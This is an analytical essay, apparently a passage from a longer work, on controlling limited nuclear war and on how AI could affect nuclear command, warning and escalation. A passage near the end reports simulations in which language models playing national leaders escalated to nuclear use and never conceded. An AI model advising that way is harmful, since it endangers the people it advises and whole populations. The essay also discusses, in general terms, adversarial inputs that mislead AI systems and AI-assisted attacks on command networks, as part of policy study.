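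Colby's argument starts with an enemy that uses only a few nuclear weapons at first. In one of his scenarios, North Korea has about two dozen nuclear missiles on mobile launchers and is losing a conventional war. It fires a few at military bases in South Korea or Japan and keeps the rest to threaten cities. North Korea might not believe a threat of massive retaliation, just as Kissinger had feared Moscow might not, but it would have more reason to hesitate if the United States could also respond with a small strike. He mainly wants to prevent such a war, and he thinks weapons a president might realistically use deter better than weapons that would be irrational to use.

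He also thinks both sides would have strong reasons to stop. When each has nuclear forces that can survive an attack, neither gains anything from a large exchange. In his view, the number of weapons, the choice of targets and the terms on offer would still matter after one weapon had exploded. He admits that limiting escalation would be extremely hard and in some cases perhaps impossible, but he argues that a country with no limited options has given up on control in advance.

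Colby's proposals partly address the problem of ending the war. He would confine the first strikes to military targets in the area where the fighting began, sparing the enemy's leaders, its strategic forces and their command. The United States would tell the enemy what the limits were and offer acceptable terms. He even thinks a small nuclear strike could be less likely to cause escalation than a conventional attack on an enemy's leadership. In the 1973 Middle East war, he argues, an Israeli nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration might have been less dangerous than large attacks on Soviet supply aircraft or Arab leaders.

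Ball would not have rejected all of this, since he allowed that a few carefully conducted attacks might do some good. But Colby wants the United States to be able to use nuclear weapons "iteratively, in a precisely controlled fashion", and Ball doubted that the command system could support this for long. Colby lists Ball's paper in a footnote among the influential works on the subject, but does not answer its argument about command. He writes that waging a limited nuclear war would "absolutely require a refined command and control system", and treats modernising that system as perhaps the most important of his recommendations. He therefore agrees with Ball that control depends on the command system, but assumes that money and effort can make the system good enough. He also suggests striking regional command centres in a war with China, which would make it harder for China's leaders to see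 that the strike was limited and to restrain their own forces in the region.

Ball replied that unreliable options return a president to the old choice between large-scale retaliation and doing nothing. According to LIN, the country would also have spent a great deal on accurate missiles whose crews may lack the information to use them as intended. Ball preferred non-nuclear deterrence, and he wrote, in a passage the Federation of American Scientists quotes, that prudence alone should direct strategic thinking towards avoiding incidents.

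Colby also prefers conventional forces, but he doubts that the United States can count on being stronger everywhere for decades. His argument is convincing for a single small nuclear reply made while the command system is still mostly intact, because an option that will probably work once is worth having as long as no plan depends on using it repeatedly. Ball's argument is stronger for a longer campaign, since an enemy able to attack the command system would also know how fragile the later steps were, which weakens their value as a threat. US policy has moved in Colby's direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) found that the Nuclear Posture Review of that year again gave more weight to nuclear strikes below the strategic level.

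### Theatre war and weaker command systems

By 1989, Ball had extended the question from intercontinental forces to war in a single theatre. His references in *Controlling Theatre Nuclear War* include works on NATO's nuclear procedures, wartime bunkers in Britain and West Germany, and Soviet interception of Western signals. An alliance adds difficulties that a single government does not have. Carter had pointed out that deciding to use the nuclear weapons based in Europe might require a conference of NATO leaders, which would be no easier to arrange than contact within the US military. Battlefield weapons were also near the front, where an advancing army could capture them.

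Control could begin to slip before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. In *Provocative Plans*, Ball (1991) criticised the US Navy's strategy for the North Pacific, under which American forces would move towards Soviet home waters in a crisis and attack submarines, ships and bases at the start of a war. The Soviet Union kept missile submarines in protected areas of those waters, so a conventional campaign there could have threatened part of its nuclear force. Ball thought the interaction between the two sides' plans created strong pressures to escalate.

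Press finds a similar danger in countries with weaker command systems. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, he argues, rely on nuclear weapons to offset their enemies' stronger conventional forces. If they are losing a war, they plan to use a few nuclear weapons to make the enemy stop. They would need everything that Ball thought a limited war required, including a clear picture of the battlefield after days or weeks of bombardment and a way to negotiate afterwards. But almost every major American campaign since 1991 has opened with strikes on the enemy's radars, communications and leaders. Some countries use the same networks for conventional and nuclear forces, so these strikes could damage nuclear command even if Washington tried to avoid it.

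This damage disrupts controlled use more easily than simple retaliation, so Press thinks such states may disperse their weapons, delegate authority or fire much sooner. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, adds that weak command systems undermine even the common assumption that a secure ability to retaliate is easy to obtain. This is a problem for Colby's North Korean scenario, which assumes a command system resilient enough to let the regime hold back its remaining missiles. Press would be surprised if a major conventional war in Korea did not become nuclear.

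Bracken, who names Ball among the analysts who exposed the weakness of American communications, wants governments to plan for this danger. He proposes that military planners distinguish attacks meant to destroy an enemy's communications from attacks that disrupt them as a side effect, and estimate the damage in advance, as they do for civilian casualties. He does not want to ban such attacks, but he worries that civilian leaders may approve a "conventional" attack without realising that it will also cut off the enemy's nuclear forces.

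His main evidence is what happened to the American government on 11 September 2001. Air defence commanders in Colorado asked three times for someone from the Federal Aviation Administration to join an emergency call. The official who joined fourteen minutes later knew nothing about the emergency procedures. President George W. Bush was out of touch, flying to a Louisiana air base where an unrelated exercise involved loading live nuclear warheads onto bombers. Vladimir Putin wanted reassurance about the raised American alert level, but the White House could not put him through.

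A small attack had badly disrupted communications it was not aimed at. This supports the first half of Ball's argument but not the second, because nobody escalated. However, the United States was not at war with Russia, and neither government had reason to expect a nuclear strike from the other within minutes. No two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody has observed the whole chain from lost contact to a larger war. Carter wrote that there are "no experts on nuclear war", and hoped that this would remain true. Bracken points out that the US Army learned to fight in the Second World War through two years of setbacks and corrections, and nuclear commanders cannot learn that way.

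## What artificial intelligence changes in nuclear command

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples, but like nuclear commanders, they have no nuclear wars to learn from. Armed forces may still use them in many parts of nuclear command. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. A government that keeps AI out of its own command system would still face the risks from AI used around or against that system.

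### Do writers on AI cite Ball?

Three works on nuclear command in the computer age reason much as Ball did but do not cite him. Johnson's (2021) *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* starts from Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, and none of its 157 notes mentions Ball. The other two are Trinkunas and Lin's (2026) *Introduction*, which opens a collection on new technologies and nuclear stability, and Hayes's (2015) *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, which is mainly about computer networks and barely touches on AI. Three works are too few to show that nobody writing on AI cites Ball, but they give no reason to credit his paper with shaping the debate.

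Hayes comes closest to Ball's argument. He writes that American and Soviet command posts remained vulnerable after decades of upgrades, which reduced confidence that leaders could control their forces before, during or after a nuclear war. He bases this on official American studies from 1971 to 1982. He also quotes the Pentagon's communications agency, which in 2010 called the nuclear command network a "patchwork of disparate systems". LIN had called the same network a "patchwork" in 1983.

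LIN may be a personal link between Ball and the present debate. The condensation came from an MIT computer address. Two years later, a contributor named Herb Lin used the same address in RISKS-FORUM Digest's *RISKS-1.6* (1985), an issue of a mailing list on computer hazards. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, co-author of the 2026 essay, has a physics doctorate from MIT, and a Herbert Lin wrote *Software for ballistic missile defense* for MIT's Center for International Studies. These are probably all the same person, but none of these sources confirms it.

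### Warning of an attack

AI could help most in early warning, when officers have to decide what their sensors have detected. A research rocket and a nuclear missile can look alike on radar. Johnson thinks software that quickly tells them apart, or distinguishes a conventional missile from a nuclear one, could prevent false alarms. This might help countries without the satellites and forward radars of the United States and Russia most. China, for instance, might be less likely to mistake an American conventional operation for a nuclear attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

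Automatic alarms caused trouble long before AI. Trinkunas and Lin recount that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alert at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases in the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin it set off the wrong alarm, which signalled the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Better software at Duluth might have recognised the bear, but the wrong alarm at Volk was a separate fault that mattered only because the bases shared their alerts.

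The value of a better detector depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, about one alarm in eleven would be real, but most would still be false. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in a hundred per day, and about ten in eleven alarms would be real even with the original system. Officers who had sensibly learned to doubt the system in peacetime would have to judge when to start believing it.

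They would also have little evidence of how well the software worked. Trinkunas and Lin point out that developers have very few real nuclear events on which to train it. They may have to generate data from simulations and war games, which can introduce errors. Software trained on secret data may produce different results from software trained on public data, and the officer on duty may get no explanation of either result. An enemy also has an incentive to feed false data to the sensors or damage them.

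The problem Ball described begins after the first warning, when leaders need to assess the damage with some of their sensors and ground stations gone. AI might use the reports that still arrive to estimate the damage better than a tired staff could. But its developers would have no real examples of a network damaged by nuclear explosions to train it on, and it could not recover reports that never arrived.

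### Combining reports and advising leaders

According to Hayes, military information systems in American wars since 1991 overwhelmed commanders and the teams assessing damage with too much information, and this may have been the systems' main problem. Software that sifts reports could help, and Trinkunas and Lin think robust AI might help leaders notice important signals and choose responses better suited to calming a crisis. Such help would ease one of the problems Ball identified, the limited space and staff aboard the president's command aircraft.

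An AI summary can look more certain than the reports behind it, and language models sometimes invent facts. People under time pressure also tend to accept a machine's conclusion as less biased than a human one, a habit called automation bias. Trinkunas and Lin expect trust in new systems to swing between unreasonable doubt and overconfidence, so a leader might ignore a correct warning or accept a false one.

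Johnson allows in a note that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect faster decisions. Hayes would rather slow the process down. He doubts that more data can help much in the few minutes before a submarine's missile arrives, and thinks it may give leaders false confidence. Trinkunas and Lin would remove the need to decide before missiles arrive. If the United States gave up its land-based missiles, which an enemy can destroy in their silos, and relied on submarines and aircraft, a president could wait until nuclear strikes had verifiably landed before responding. This would protect the ability to retaliate more than the ability to fight a limited war, since the president would be waiting while the enemy damaged the command system.

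False information can also reach leaders through the public. In 2017, according to Johnson, American forces in Korea received fake text and Facebook messages ordering an evacuation. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in 2019, false stories and doctored images spread in India during an election campaign and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Ball expected public anger or horror to put pressure on leaders once nuclear weapons had killed people. AI tools make it easier to create such pressure before anyone has fired, although Johnson concedes that nobody has seen these techniques used in a nuclear crisis.

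Language models could also advise leaders directly, and researchers have begun to test how they behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. The models escalated to nuclear use despite the taboo against it, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

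The last result matters most for limited war, because advocates such as Colby rely on both sides seeing good reasons to stop. A model that reduces its attacks but never concedes anything might be a poor adviser on ending a war. The result is weaker evidence about human leaders. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

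Payne's main findings are about how the models answered threats and judged each other, while Ball's argument was about leaders who cannot learn what has happened or cannot reach their forces. An experimenter could test Ball's argument by running the same crisis twice, once with every message arriving and once with a third of the damage reports missing and some orders arriving hours late. If the second version escalated further, that would be evidence that lost contact leads to a larger war, which is the least supported step in Ball's argument.

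### Carrying orders, and faults that many machines share

Software that reroutes messages around damage could make a command network more robust. It could try every surviving path in seconds and send urgent orders first, which would help with the overcrowded channels Ball expected even after an attack on other targets. However, it can work only if some path survives. The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 cut or damaged eight undersea cables, and Hayes reports that most American military communications to Korea were unavailable afterwards. Good routing software could have made better use of the remaining capacity but could not have replaced the cables.

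Another danger of using the same software at many sites is that one flaw can disable them all. Herb Lin made this point in 1985 about computers for missile defence, when he objected to a table of failure rates that assumed each platform would fail independently. Martin Moore replied in RISKS-FORUM Digest's *RISKS-1.10* (1985) with a new table for a system of 100 platforms, one of which had already failed from a cause the others might share. If that cause had a 70 per cent chance of disabling each of the others, the chance that at least 30 platforms would still work was about 51 per cent. If it had a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, the chance that at least five would still work was about one in 300.

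Identical copies of an AI system would be closer to the second case if an enemy found an input that reliably misled them. A hundred command posts would then offer little more protection than one. Engineers could reduce this danger by using different software at different posts, but that costs more and makes it harder for the posts to work together. Hayes recommends simple systems, backups that do not depend on computer networks, and a separation between critical and less critical parts. He notes that during the Cold War the looser links between American commands limited the spread of errors, while the centralised Soviet system passed them on quickly.

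These measures would help retaliation more than limited war, because a backup radio or telephone cannot replace software that combines damage reports and draws up new plans.

### AI-assisted hacking and the cost of attack

Ball thought the Soviet Union could cancel out American improvements to the command system at relatively little expense. Hacking might seem to make attack even cheaper, because without using any warheads, a successful intrusion could cut forces off from their commanders or corrupt the information they receive.

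AI can help both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Johnson points to work by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on using AI to find weaknesses in conventional military systems before an enemy does.

Ball's cost argument does not fully apply to cyberattacks. A more accurate missile, or a second one, can still destroy a strengthened bunker, but repairing a software flaw blocks every attack that relied on it. Defenders can also test their own network as often as they like, while attackers can seldom rehearse on it. Much of the American nuclear network that Hayes described in 2015 still ran on teletype and telephone lines, which gave hackers less to attack than modern equipment would.

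But the Pentagon was already trying to move that network towards internet-like systems, and an official advisory board had found counterfeit parts and parts containing malicious software in military communications. Old custom-built systems can also be slow to repair. An attacker who finds one flaw in widely shared software may be able to use it against many sites. AI therefore makes it easier to attack defenders who repair slowly, but it may not make it easier to attack those who search their own systems for flaws before attackers do.

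Leaders' doubts about their command network could do harm even if no cyberattack succeeds. Johnson mentions reports that the United States used cyber operations to undermine Iranian and North Korean confidence in their missiles. Leaders can count the runways an enemy has bombed, but they may not know whether an intruder is already inside their network. If they suspect the network will fail when they need it, they have the same reason to act early that Ball saw in physical vulnerability. AI would strengthen that suspicion if it made intrusions more common.

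### Conventional war near nuclear forces

Johnson's main concern is AI in conventional weapons. Software that combines satellite images and other data may help one side find mobile missile launchers or submarines, which precise conventional weapons could then destroy. If the United States attacked Chinese air defences or command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, Chinese leaders might see the start of an attempt to disarm them, even if American commanders saw an ordinary campaign. The Chinese leaders' belief matters more than the real American capability. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often from outdated or inaccurate projections, so China could fear being disarmed before the United States has the technology to do it.

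The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge gives reason to doubt that technology would be the main cause of escalation. Her *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examined Cold War cases and found that it seldom had been. Trinkunas and Lin cite another sceptic, Matthew Kroenig, who doubts that new technologies will affect the risk of nuclear war more than politics does. Johnson comes close to this view, despite his subject, because he argues that technology influences war mainly through its political and psychological effects. Press described much the same danger arising without AI, from American campaigns that open with strikes on radars and communications. AI would make such strikes more effective, or at least more frightening, but governments would still choose to plan them.

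The war in Ukraine offers some support for the sceptics. Both sides have used new technologies extensively. Ukraine has largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet and bombed its oil industry with the help of drones, and Trinkunas and Lin observe that none of this has so far contributed to nuclear escalation. They add that it is too early to draw firm lessons. The war is also between a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence of what would happen if each side could threaten the other's nuclear forces.

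AI surveillance may also be easier to fool than its buyers hope. Trinkunas and Lin recall that protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 dazzled cameras with hand-held lasers and used masks and umbrellas to defeat facial recognition. An army could try similar tricks to hide its mobile missiles. If a potential attacker could not be sure of finding them all, a first strike would remain too risky. But a government that does not trust its disguises might spread out its missiles, plan to launch on warning or delegate authority to fire. Trinkunas and Lin list the last two among the likely responses to new threats, and both would make a war harder to control.

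### What the Biden–Xi statement covers

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls this "low-hanging fruit". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that they agreed easily because neither would ever have considered handing the decision to AI. Elected leaders who proposed it would face a public outcry, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up important decisions.

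The agreement covers only the human decision, which is one step in a longer process, so Trinkunas and Lin go too far when they describe it as one "to exclude AI from nuclear command and control". Before the decision, software may have identified the attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible replies. Afterwards, software may route the order, assess the damage and advise on whether to strike again. A president who launched missiles because an AI system mistook a rocket test for an attack would have fully complied with the agreement, as would a president who ordered a pause that faulty software failed to deliver.

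American domestic policy has a similar gap. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that this policy does not address how civilian and military AI rules apply to nuclear command. The Biden administration's declaration on responsible military use of AI remains formally in place.

Johnson suggests broader measures, in which nuclear powers would prohibit or limit AI throughout nuclear command and ban attacks on one another's command networks. Restrictions on AI would be hard to verify, since an inspector cannot easily tell what software a command post is running, and a broad ban would also give up possible gains in early warning. A ban on attacking command networks is closer to Ball's concern, because it would protect the links that leaders need to limit and end a war. But governments would have to give up attacks they have long favoured in their war plans.
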